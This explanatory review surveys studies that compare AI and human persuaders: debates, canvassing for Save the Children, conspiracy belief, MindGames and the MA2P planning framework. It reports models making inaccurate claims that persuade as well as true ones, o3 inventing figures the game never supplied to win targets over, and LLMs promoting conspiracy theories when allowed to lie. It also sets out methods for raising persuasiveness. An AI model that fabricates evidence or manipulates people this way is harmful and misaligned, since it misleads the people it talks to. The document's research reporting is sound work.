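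today's target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations completed. If E is 51 words and the AI has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words.

The slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The difference between them was 0.0 points, and its interval (−1.7 to 1.6) fell within the 3-point margin for treating them as equal. The unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the slowed one (2.8 to 5.5).

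Throughput therefore explains the AI's lead over the best human group, but it leaves much of the lead over ordinary people unexplained. The slowed AI's effect was about 9.7 points, roughly twice the 4.7 points for random laypeople. This comparison is rough because the laypeople took part in a different experiment, but it suggests that the AI would keep a lead of about 5 points over them at a debater's pace.

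The handicap also changed both the length and the speed of the AI's replies. Shorter messages contain less information, and a delay of a minute and a half gives people time to get bored or look at something else. Seven replies at that pace add up to about eleven minutes of waiting. Participants enjoyed the slowed AI less and rated it 7.5 points more human-like, which might have made them readier to argue back. To separate the effects of length and delay, researchers would need to test one AI that writes 55 words instantly and another that writes 294 words after a pause.

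Some of the experiment's conditions favoured whoever could write fastest. Human persuaders could not paste text into the chat, which kept out chatbot-written replies but also meant that a debater with hours of research had to retype every prepared argument. A real campaign could give its staff ready-made paragraphs to paste. Participants also earned about £12 an hour, and people are more likely to read a 300-word reply when they are paid to be there. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14 minutes of sustained typed conversation is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

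### Do more facts explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because its speed let it make more factual claims. They measured claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. An automated system extracted the claims from each message and checked them by web search. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed AI made about 12.

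They then compared claims with persuasion across 13 conditions, including human groups and AI systems. The average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in average effect (R² = 0.89). On this scale, each doubling of claims goes with the same increase in persuasion. Going from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, went with 4.2 points of extra effect, or about 2.6 points per doubling.

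Other results support the idea. Slowing the AI lowered participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 11.8 points each, but lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood by only 6 or 7. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, whether the persuader was a person or an AI made no significant difference.

The R² of 0.89 is weaker evidence than it looks because it describes 13 averages, and averaging removes most of the noise that makes individual people hard to predict. The conditions also differed in more than the number of claims. The AI models wrote more and replied faster than the people, and the debaters had more training, better pay and more preparation than the random laypeople. Any of these differences could raise both the number of claims and the persuasive effect, and nobody varied the number of claims at random while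 keeping everything else the same.

The coached debaters don't fit the account well either. Their claims per conversation rose by 1.6, or 54%, which implies an increase from about 3.0 to about 4.6. The slowed AI made 12 and persuaded people no better. If each doubling of claims added 2.6 points, the AI should have led the debaters by about 3.6 points, but the upper end of the interval for the actual difference is 1.6. Perhaps the debaters chose their facts better or made more of each one, a human skill that the number of claims doesn't measure. Or perhaps the amount of text matters more than the number of claims in it. The debaters' messages and the slowed AI's were of similar length, so word count predicts their tie better than claim count does.

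In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested causes more directly, by removing one ingredient at a time from conversations in which GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. No human persuaders took part. The 1,290 people in the first experiment began with an average belief of about 82 out of 100, and the researchers gave different groups different versions of the AI:

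| Instructions to GPT-4 | Words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 points |
| Keep replies as short as possible | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 points |
| Inform, don't persuade | – | – | 11.6 points |
| Use no evidence or reasoned argument | – | – | 3.8 points |

Removing evidence and argument from GPT-4's text cut its persuasive effect by about two-thirds, which shows that fluent, friendly text is much less persuasive without substance. The result does not isolate the effect of facts, because the text lost its arguments along with its evidence, and GPT-4 told more stories instead.

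Halving the length and cutting the claims by a third did not detectably reduce the effect, but the experiment was too small to settle whether claim density matters. It could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points between versions. At 2.6 points per doubling of claims, losing a third of them would reduce the effect by only about 1.5 points. The result does make it unlikely that most of the effect depends on sheer volume.

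A second experiment tested GPT-5.2 on 903 people. Some had a full conversation with it, while others got a single message responding to the reasons they had given for their belief. The single message had about 79% of the full conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). Most of the persuasion therefore didn't require the AI to follow the person's reactions or choose when to make a point, though it did require an answer to what the person had said.

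Costello and colleagues suggest that people might do as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters partly supports this, although those debaters had researched a fixed list of ten issues. Few people could supply such evidence about whatever conspiracy theory a stranger names. None of these experiments varied how confidently the AI wrote, so the assertive tone that accompanied Claude's lead in the quiz could also contribute to AI's persuasiveness.

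If the number of claims matters, newer models should have an advantage. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the 2025 study of 19 models, although it had the same persuasion instructions and argued about 60 of the same issues. The newer model is the obvious explanation, but the studies were not a controlled comparison. Each additional claim would also add less than the one before, and readers have limited time.

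### False claims work too

Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, which is unsurprising when a participant has only 14 minutes to weigh 37 claims from the AI. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, so a more persuasive AI could leave people either better or worse informed than a human campaigner would.

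The participants in these contests responded to what looked like evidence, but most of them had no quick way of telling whether it was true. In July 2026 Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quoted the psychologist Tom Stafford, who called fact-based persuasion "good news for human reasonableness". He has a point, since people who ignored evidence would be very hard to correct.

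Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They had LLMs argue for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and they found no consistent advantage for the true side. Participants rated the AI as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy theory.

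Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, which have few true facts to support them. The same rule would probably reduce an AI's persuasiveness less in an argument about the monarchy or the pension age, where both sides have plenty of true facts to choose from.

### Raising money for Save the Children

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to give money, whereas moving a slider costs them nothing. They chose Save the Children as the cause, which suited the human side because the canvassing firm AppcoUK had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, an average of £36.50 each. Eighteen of the firm's canvassers took part, again at £140 an hour and with the same prizes for the top four.

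Their opponent was Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistently persuasive model in the policy experiments. An earlier study of petitions and other political action had given the researchers reason to change the model's instructions, as it found that dense information moves people's behaviour less than their opinions. This time they told the model to give concrete facts about what an individual donation achieves. After chatting for a median of ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

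In the revised paper, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. Each point is one penny per participant, so the AI brought in about 21p more per person than a neutral chat did, and the canvassers about 7p more. The AI's effect was 3.2 times the canvassers', so the researchers describe the AI as more than three times as effective. In the June version, the effects were 17.2 and 6.4 points, a ratio of 2.7.

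The ratio is less certain than the lead because it depends on dividing by the canvassers' effect, which had an interval of 0 to 12.8 points in the June analysis. If the AI's lead stayed at 10.8 points, a true canvasser effect of 2 points would make the AI more than six times as effective, and an effect of 12 points would make it less than twice as effective. The lead had a narrower interval, from 6.4 to 15.1 points. People who had talked to the AI were 6.0 points more likely to give something, and the donors among them gave a share of their bonus that was 12.9 points larger.

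Participants also answered 14 questions about techniques their partner might have used, and they rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every one. The largest differences were on helping them form a definite plan to act (15.0 points) and on building up from small commitments to larger ones (12.6 points). The researchers had not told Claude to do either, so it may have used these techniques unprompted. But the higher ratings on all 14 questions could also reflect a halo effect, in which people who liked a conversation rate everything about it highly. The transcripts would be better evidence of technique than the ratings.

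Participants were giving away part of a £1 bonus they had just received, which is much easier than giving £36.50 of their own money, and the canvassers had presumably learned their trade in person. The policy results suggest that speed and length helped Claude here too, but nobody has tested whether it would still raise more than the canvassers if slowed to their typing speed.

### How much was left months later

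The researchers followed up in September 2026, nearly a year after the first conversations and at least three and a half months after the last experiment. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

The AI kept about 15% of its original effect and the human persuaders about 5%. Those percentages make the AI's influence look much more durable, but a small error in either of the later figures would change them a lot. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. With the 20-point standard deviation assumed earlier, an experiment would need roughly 2,800 people in each group to reliably detect a 1.5-point difference.

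Canvassers can do better in other settings. Hackenburg and colleagues cite field experiments in which extended conversations with canvassers durably changed political attitudes. In their study, the canvassers were typing to strangers about issues the debaters had picked, so the near-total loss of the human effect is weak evidence of what canvassing can achieve.

How much the fading matters depends on what the persuader wants. People donated to Save the Children within minutes of the conversation, and a later change of mind would not undo the donation. If a party wanted votes several months later, little of the effect of a single chat with a person or an AI would remain, and the party would have to reach the same people again.

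## Tests of reading what another person knows and wants

The contests with debaters and canvassers measured changes of opinion, which can't show how well either side understood the person it was talking to. Psychologists have tests of this understanding, but in most of them the test-taker observes a situation without taking part. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and somebody moves it to a box while she is away. The test-taker has to predict where she will look for it. LLMs have passed many tests like this, though some failed when researchers changed small details of the story. Passing also doesn't prove that the test-taker thought about Sally's beliefs, because knowing that people look for things where they left them is enough to get the answer right.

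A persuader has to find out what someone thinks and then change it, which takes planning theory of mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this ability with a game called MindGames. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses the game with a newer model, OpenAI's o3, and with people as targets.

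### Two facts that win and two that lose

In each game, a persuader chats with a target about three proposals, A, B and C. In one scenario, about policy on LLMs, each proposal may raise, lower or leave unchanged the safety of LLMs, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, and the target knows five. The persuader has to get the target to choose a particular proposal, in this case A.

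In this example, the target likes all three things, so each increase adds a point and each decrease subtracts one. In the table below, the four facts the target lacks come from Moore and colleagues' example, and the other five are made-up values that fit their rules.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at the start | Score after two facts | Score after all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
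| A | 0 | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | +1 (unknown) | +1 (unknown) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −1 (unknown) | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target starts out preferring C, the only proposal it knows anything good about. To win it over to A, the persuader has to tell it both that A speeds up development and that C makes LLMs less safe. If the target learns only the fact about A, it rates A and C equally and keeps its earlier choice. If the persuader tells it everything, it learns that B improves both speed and trust, and chooses B.

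The facts that help depend on the target. The same fact about A would count against A if the target disliked fast development. The researchers varied the targets' values and gaps in knowledge from game to game, so no standard pitch would work every time.

A persuader who states facts at random will occasionally win. If n is the number of random picks, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is:

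P = (7/9)^n × [1 − 2(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

The first part is the chance of never picking either of the two harmful facts about B. The part in square brackets is the chance that the picks then include both useful facts. With few picks, the persuader probably misses a useful fact, and with many, it probably picks a harmful one. Six picks works best, winning 7.5% of the time.

### A strict bot and more obliging people

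Moore and colleagues first used a simple bot as the target. It answered questions about what it knew and liked, volunteered nothing, believed every fact it was told and ignored everything else. Persuaders could see the target's values and knowledge on their screen in about half of the games and had to ask about them in the rest.

Two further experiments used people instead of the bot as targets. In one, the researchers assigned the targets values to role-play and offered them a $1 bonus for choosing the best proposal under those values. In the other, the targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey. The table shows how often persuaders got the choice they wanted.

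| Target | People, values hidden | o3, values hidden | People, values shown | o3, values shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People in an assigned role | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own views | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it replies. Against a bot whose values it couldn't see, o3 did no better than picking at random, and people won nearly five times as often as it did. When the bot's values were on the screen, o3 won about three times as often as people.

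The human persuaders who faced the bot set a modest benchmark. They were 124 online panel members from the 2025 study, paid $15 an hour plus $1 for each win, and their results ranged from winning every game to winning none. Persuaders had to keep track of up to 17 pieces of information, and Moore and colleagues suspect that many struggled to understand the instructions. That would explain why they did no better when they could see the target's values, which should have made the game much easier. Salespeople or professional negotiators might do far better than 29%.

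With human targets, o3's deficit disappeared. When the role-playing targets' values were hidden, o3 led human persuaders by 17 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 43 games by o3 and 44 by people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 points in people's favour to nearly 40 in o3's. That range is too wide to establish that o3 either beats or matches people.

Few games remained because the researchers discarded about half of the completed ones, keeping a game only if the target's choice before the conversation was the best one under the target's own values and knowledge. Among targets with their own views, they discarded 61% of games, and o3's 94% win rate is 17 wins out of 18.

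When the researchers included the discarded games, o3 had a significant lead with people who held their own views, even when their values were hidden. With role-playing targets, its lead was borderline and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Its lead when it could see the values is better established, because it appeared with both kinds of human target, whether or not the discarded games were included.

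The human side of the comparison is also in some doubt. One published conversation, which the researchers attribute to a human persuader talking to someone with their own views, reads so much like a chatbot's work that the persuader may have used one.

### Asking and telling

Moore and colleagues also counted two things that persuaders did: asking what the target knew or valued, and stating facts about the proposals. These are the averages per game when the target's values were hidden:

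| Target | Questions by people | Facts from people | Questions by o3 | Facts from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | 6.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| People in an assigned role | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| People with their own views | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 5.1 |

People playing against the bot asked more than two questions for every fact they stated. o3 stated more than five facts per game, although two well-chosen facts would have been enough.

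In one published game, o3 opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It repeated the pitch twice before asking how the bot felt about either effect, and the bot turned out to dislike both. o3 then tried and failed to persuade the bot by arguing that faster progress would bring regulation sooner, and that A's effect on safety was about three times as large as its other effects. That figure appears nowhere in the game, which only specifies whether something goes up, goes down or stays the same.

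OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, did the same in the 2025 study, stating an average of 2.3 facts in its opening message, compared with 0.5 for people. People's success rate rose from zero after one message to 20% by the third and 29% by the eighth, while the models' success rate stayed about the same however many messages they sent. Moore and colleagues also found that people asked about everything they needed to know in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%.

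Human targets made asking less necessary because they volunteered what they wanted or revealed it by asking about it, and both people and o3 asked them far fewer questions. With role-playing targets whose values were hidden, o3 asked fewer than one relevant question every two games and still won half the time. It asked more than five times as many when it had already been given the answers, which is the opposite of what a persuader would do if it asked questions to fill gaps in its knowledge.

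### Does o3 persuade without planning theory of mind?

A careful selection of facts can't explain most of o3's success with human targets. Moore and colleagues' best evidence for this comes from working out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as the people did. When the human targets were role-playing and their values were hidden, o3 won 51% of the games, but it would have won only 2% of them if the bot had been the target.

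The human persuaders would also have won only 2% of their games against the bot, instead of 34%. People from the same online panel won 29% against the real bot, so ordinary people can choose facts carefully when nothing else will work, but they mostly didn't do so with a human target. If planning theory of mind is unnecessary for o3 in this setting, it seems nearly as unnecessary for people.

Part of the difference between 2% and 51% arises because the bot kept its earlier choice when two proposals looked equally good, while a person could oblige the persuader without losing anything. In about a fifth of games, the human target and the bot would have chosen different but equally good proposals. In another 19%, the human made a better choice than the bot would have, and in almost no games did the human make a worse one. So o3 did not win by leading people into obvious mistakes, although its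 targets seldom ended up with the proposal that was best for them. Targets in this experiment earned an average bonus of 9 cents, compared with 55 cents for human persuaders.

o3 also made things up. It told one target that a wider school menu would lead to 15–20% food waste, and another that 2% of an ocean-energy project's revenue would go towards restoring kelp and coral. Both chose the proposal that o3 wanted. The game supplied neither figure, and the bot would have disregarded both.

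Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding people with information, which would fit the link between claim density and persuasion in the contests with debaters. Their statistics give this little support. After they controlled for who was persuading and message length, the number of different facts a persuader stated had no significant relation to success. Among role-playing targets, longer messages were associated with less success. This analysis is weak evidence either way, because o3 wrote about 41 words per message and people about 16, so the effect of length is hard to separate from the effect of being o3. The analysis also counts only the game's nine facts, so it leaves out the claims o3 invented.

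It is less certain that o3 lacks planning theory of mind altogether. Moore and colleagues propose that people understand beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour, while o3 relies on associations between situations and persuasive moves, but they accept that the results can't establish this. o3 may have failed against the bot because it planned too few steps ahead or lost track of what it had learned. A model trained mostly on cooperative human conversation may also do badly with a partner that never volunteers information.

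The bot sometimes missed what persuaders told it. It relied on another LLM, GPT-4o, to detect facts and questions in each message. In a check of 74 messages, a human rater judged that 34 contained facts, and GPT-4o missed the facts in 8 of those.

The 2025 study provides the best evidence of how well a model could do if it asked questions. Moore and colleagues changed the game so that o1-preview had to choose on every turn between asking a question and stating a fact. Its success against the bot with hidden values rose from about 20% to 80%, roughly what it achieved when it could see the values. Showing it one well-played game raised its success to 60%, but suggesting that it ask questions did not help. Each of these figures comes from only 20 games, so the true rate behind the 80% could be below 60% or above 90%, but the rise from 20% to 80% is too large to put down to chance.

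o1-preview could use a target's answers, but it often didn't try to get them. Models without step-by-step reasoning, such as GPT-4o, also asked more questions in the modified games but did not win more often. The researchers did not report results for o3 in the modified games, but if it resembles o1-preview, a developer could correct much of its weakness by changing its instructions or adding a separate step for asking questions.

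Human skill may matter more with targets who think hard about what they hear. Psychologists distinguish a central route to persuasion, in which people examine the content of a message, from a peripheral route, in which they rely on cues such as how confident it sounds. Moore and colleagues predict that people may out-persuade models like o3 on the central route, where a tailored argument should count for more, but they have not tested this. An AI out-argued the debaters on policy questions in long conversations, which gives some reason to doubt the prediction, but nobody measured how carefully those participants were thinking.

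### Newer models

o3 is now more than a year and a half old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of MindGames on a model released in 2026. Other tests cover slightly newer models.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested whether models could plan actions that would give others particular beliefs, without using persuasive talk. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and beat the human participants, although its performance depended more on context than theirs did. For some models, but not GPT-5, failing a question-and-answer test of theory of mind predicted failure on the matching planning task. Developers therefore can't rely on question-and-answer tests to predict how well a capable model plans.

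GPT-5 did much worse than people at seeking information. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026) tests how participants with private information share it, protect it and ask for what they lack. On its measure of inquiry, people scored 0.78, and the best-performing AI, a version of GPT-5 with coaching in theory of mind, scored 0.32. The human sample was only three people in each of five scenarios, and another LLM did the scoring. Still, a gap that large is hard to dismiss entirely, and it matches the MindGames result.

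Models can also misread information that they already have. *Mind or Message?* (2026) analysed 160 negotiations between LLM agents whose true preferences the researchers knew. The agents almost always reached agreement, but 76.6% of their deals missed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. When the researchers changed what an agent stood to gain but kept the conversation record the same, the agent's estimate of its partner's preferences also shifted, as if it were projecting its own interests onto the partner. Human negotiators often overlook shared interests too, so finding out who does it more would require giving people the same test.

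### When the persuader already has personal data

In MindGames, showing o3 the bot's values raised the model's success rate from 6% to 65%, as would be expected if AI's weak point is asking for such information. Outside the laboratory, personalisation usually relies on much cruder data, such as a voter's age and party.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether basic personal data helps a debater persuade. Each of 900 participants had a short online debate with either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. With these data, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters in 64.4% of the comparisons that weren't ties. This means the odds of greater agreement after the debate were 81% higher, with an interval from 26% to 161%. Without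 the data, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people. Human debaters who received the data were not detectably more persuasive than those who didn't.

The study of 19 models by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners, which appeared in *Science* in December 2025, found a much smaller benefit. Across its 76,977 participants, personalisation consistently added less than one percentage point. Two other methods did more:

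- **Prompting:** the UK AI Security Institute found that models were 27% more persuasive when told to emphasise facts and evidence than when simply told to be persuasive. For a typical shift of around 10 points, that is worth 2 or 3 points.
- **Post-training:** this is the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large mass of text. Training aimed at persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%. Two versions of the same frontier model, released seven months apart, also differed by more than the researchers would have predicted from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used for initial training.

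One of the study's eight prompts told models to draw out people's views before making a case, as some canvassers do. Models given this prompt were less persuasive than models given the basic instruction to persuade. This result covers only one way of prompting a model to listen, and a model that listened better might have made more use of the answers.

Both studies can be right, partly because they made different comparisons. Salvi and colleagues' 81% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 that had personal data with people who had none, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 already had over people. The *Science* study compared personalised AI with unpersonalised AI, which isolates the effect of personalisation.

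The studies were also small, with only about 150 people debating each version of GPT-4. If individual changes again have a standard deviation of 20 points, a comparison between two groups of that size can reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, so it would miss a benefit of less than one point. A small study that finds a significant effect is also likely to overestimate it, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance.

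The format may also explain some of the difference. The debates had a fixed opening, rebuttal and conclusion, which gave GPT-4 little chance to learn about its opponent. In an open conversation, people soon mention what matters to them, and even an AI with no personal data can respond to that. Similarly, in MindGames, showing o3 its target's values helped greatly against a bot that volunteered nothing, but with role-playing people its success rose only from 51% to 66%, which was not a significant increase. Researchers could test this explanation by giving an AI the same personal data in a formal debate and in an open chat.

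The *Science* study gives the better estimate for political conversations like those it tested, because it was far larger and isolated the effect of personalisation. Its result applies to the kinds of data and methods its researchers tried, and an AI that knew a person's reasons for holding a view might gain much more, as o3 did when it could see exactly what the bot wanted. Even a gain of less than one point could be worthwhile for a campaign that contacts a million people, since adding a few personal details to a prompt costs almost nothing.

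### Getting people to reveal secrets

An AI that lacks information about a target can also try to get it from them. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) described research at the UK AI Security Institute in which 16,000 people played social deduction games, where players try to work out what others are hiding. Participants had an incentive to withhold information if their partner was an AI. Gausen called the AI systems "superhuman" at getting secrets out of participants.

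The talk gives no scores for AI or people, so the size of the AI's lead is unclear. The rules also rewarded passing for a person as well as asking good questions. Participants had a reason to be guarded with an AI, so a system that seemed human would have an easier task even if its questions were ordinary. A later overview, AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), lists both inference and persuasion among the abilities that the institute's studies have demonstrated in AI.

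Success at extracting secrets doesn't contradict o3's failure against the MindGames bot, because the only aim in a deduction game is to get the information. In MindGames, o3 had to change the target's choice, and to do that it had to recognise for itself that it needed to ask first. o1-preview did better when the game made it choose between asking and telling, which suggests that such models go wrong by not recognising the need to ask.

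## Tests of timing and of thinking through alternative messages

In MindGames, o1-preview did much better once the rules made it decide on every turn whether to ask or to tell. Persuaders in ordinary conversations constantly face that decision and similar ones, such as whether to defend a point or concede it, and whether to ask for the sale today or wait. Choosing the moment for a move and predicting how alternative messages would land are separate skills. A copywriter who can tell which of two letters will raise more money may still be bad at judging when to ask for it in conversation.

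### Choosing the moment

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well LLMs time a request, in which an LLM makes the same request of people at different points in a conversation. Researchers have instead measured which moves correlate with success, and when in a conversation people's beliefs change.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), people's attitudes shifted more in conversations where the AI called on them to act, and less where it framed the exchange as an argument. Building rapport and asking personal questions were also associated with larger shifts, but only about a third and a quarter as strongly as calls to action. The state of the conversation could explain the whole pattern, because any persuader is more likely to ask for action when the other person is coming round, and to argue when they resist. The pattern is therefore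 not good evidence that a chatbot should open with a call to action. The figures in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) have a similar limitation. Probing questions from an LLM had a 45% success rate in changing people's stance and logical appeals had 50%, but these rates don't show whether either would have worked better a turn earlier.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, looked more closely at when beliefs change. They had GPT-5 argue with people over four turns about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked people for a rating from 0 to 100 after each of its messages. They sorted 84 conversations into two groups by how the ratings changed over time. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The 40 people in the other group moved a long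 way early on, then drifted partly back, and ended about 44 points closer.

The sorting method always produces as many groups as researchers ask for, and here it mostly separated people by how far they moved in total, so "two kinds of people" is more a convenient description than a discovery. The early peak is more interesting because, if it holds up, a fundraiser should ask for the donation soon after the first strong argument rather than at the end. Costello and colleagues' finding that a single tailored message had most of the effect of a full conversation also suggests this. But GPT-5 had no request to make and no chance to choose its timing, and Moore and colleagues warn that repeatedly rating a belief may itself lead people to settle on an answer.

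The closest thing to a contest between people and LLMs at choosing moves is a set of formal debates in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Thirteen computer science undergraduates and nine set-ups of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium argued about government intervention in Britain. Robinson, Williams and colleagues sorted every sentence into one of six moves: making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, asking a question, conceding and retracting. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own.

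The researchers also showed excerpts to 3,234 readers and asked which debater was more persuasive. Based on the readers' judgements, all nine LLM set-ups ranked above all 13 students. When debaters were ranked by wins under the debate rules, the LLMs did substantially worse and the students were competitive. This suggests that the students were at least no worse than the LLMs at knowing when to hold a position and when to give way, though the evidence is thin. Only 48 of the 192 debates involved a student. GPT-4o labelled the moves in those debates, so a debater could have lost because a polite "fair point" was mislabelled as a concession. Debaters may also have won because they had a better reason, not because they chose the moment well.

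### Three drafts to Daniel

Thinking through alternative messages is easier to set out as a calculation. Suppose Ruth, the cargo-bicycle seller, has three drafts of a text to her hesitant customer Daniel. For each, she estimates how likely he is to buy at once, keep talking, or break off contact, and how likely he would be to buy after one more message if he kept talking. All the numbers are invented.

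| Draft | Buys now | Keeps talking | Breaks off | Buys after one more message, if still talking | Total chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The discount ends on Friday | 25% | 25% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Shall I bring the bicycle to your hill? | 15% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 47.5% |
| What still worries you about it? | 5% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 45% |

The last column comes from a simple sum:

total chance = chance he buys now + (chance he keeps talking × chance he buys later)

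If Ruth counts only the next reply, the discount is the best draft, at 25%. If she also counts a second message, the offer to visit Daniel's hill is the best draft and the discount is the worst, because the discount drives him away half the time and leaves him feeling hurried the rest of the time.

The question looks hopeless if it is judged only by the next reply, since hardly anyone responds to a question by buying a bicycle. A system that judged messages this way would therefore rarely ask anything. Its behavior would closely resemble o3's play in MindGames, although nobody has shown that o3 plays that way because it judges messages only by the next reply.

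The question's total is also very close to the visit's. If Daniel's answer raised Ruth's chance with the following message from 50% to 55%, the question's total would rise to 49%, higher than the visit's. No salesperson can tell 50% from 55% in a case like this. Forecasts are useful for choosing between messages whose chances clearly differ, such as the discount and the visit, but not between messages whose chances are close.

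Computers should have an advantage in looking further ahead. With three drafts per turn and three possible replies to each, all of which continue the conversation, there are 9 branches after one exchange and 729 after three. An LLM can write out all of them, but this doesn't help if it imagines replies that Daniel wouldn't give.

### MA2P and its five strategies

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *MA2P*, built a system that considers alternatives before each message. Several LLM components share the work:

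1. Before the conversation, one component picks a general approach, such as appealing to authority or to what other people do. It consults a record of which approaches have succeeded on similar topics.
2. After each reply, another component infers what the target believes and wants.
3. A planning component turns the general approach into five concrete strategies for the next message.
4. A writing component uses those strategies to compose the message.
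5. After practice conversations, an evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded and adds any success to the record.

In a published example, the system has to persuade Emily to leave an unhappy relationship. It infers that she is afraid of being alone. One of its strategies is to tell a personal story about getting over a similar relationship, but an LLM would have to invent that story.

The researchers tested five models on 525 scenarios, with and without the framework, allowing at most four turns. The table shows how often each model succeeded.

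| Model | On its own | With MA2P |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 75% |
| GPT-5 mini | 51% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 66% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 53% | 80% |

For GPT-4o-mini, Zhang and colleagues also added the parts one at a time. Inferring beliefs and wishes raised success from 45% to 57%, planning strategies raised it to 66%, and the record of past successes raised it to 79%. With 525 scenarios, the 9-point gain from planning is probably not due to chance.

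This gain came from persuading another model, though. GPT-4o-mini played the target in every conversation and also judged whether the persuasion had worked. In the first row of the table, it was the persuader as well. The target was instructed to accept the advice once its belief and desire were satisfied, which favors a persuader that identifies and addresses both. Real people have no such instruction. The judge also counted clear interest, or a wish to learn more, as success. By that standard, Daniel was persuaded when he first asked about the brakes.

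The framework also lacks the most important step in Ruth's calculation. The planning component proposes strategies it predicts will work, but no component writes out the likely reply to each strategy and compares the replies. The record ranks approaches by number of successes rather than success rate, so an approach that worked 40 times in 100 attempts would outrank one that worked 9 times in 10.

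People had only a small part in the evaluation, and no human persuader took the same test. Two master's students each read 200 pairs of transcripts and preferred the MA2P version more often than the ordinary one. A first-year undergraduate held ten conversations without knowing which system was replying, and found the ordinary model more tiring because it took longer to grasp the problem.

Some of the LLM set-ups in the formal debates had a similar design, in which some components drafted candidate sentences and another picked the most persuasive. Robinson and colleagues found that these more elaborate set-ups widened the gap between how persuasive the LLMs seemed to readers and how well they did under the rules of debate. The sentence that sounds best may not be the one that moves an opponent.

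### Simulating a mind that changes

A better simulated target would make this kind of planning more trustworthy. Moore and colleagues built one around a Bayesian network, which links beliefs so that a change in one alters the probability of others. For example, someone who comes to believe that short videos shorten attention spans becomes more likely to think that social media are making people stupid.

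When a message arrives, an LLM splits it into separate claims and marks which beliefs each claim affects, in which direction and how strongly. The network then adjusts those beliefs by a fixed rule and calculates the effect on the main belief. Finally, an LLM writes the target's reply to match the updated beliefs. An ordinary simulated target has no such rule, and its belief is whatever the LLM reports next.

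When the persuader only repeated, every turn, that the claim was true or false, ordinary LLM targets changed their beliefs more than they did in response to GPT-5's real arguments. In one case, repetition shifted a target's belief by 89 points, while argument shifted it by less than half a point. The network-based target's belief shifted less under repetition than under argument, as a sensible person's would.

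Moore and colleagues then ranked six persuaders, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and the one that only repeated itself. That one came second against one kind of LLM target without the updating rule, first against the other, and last against the network-based target. A company that tested sales chatbots on an ordinary simulated customer could therefore end up choosing one that only repeats itself.

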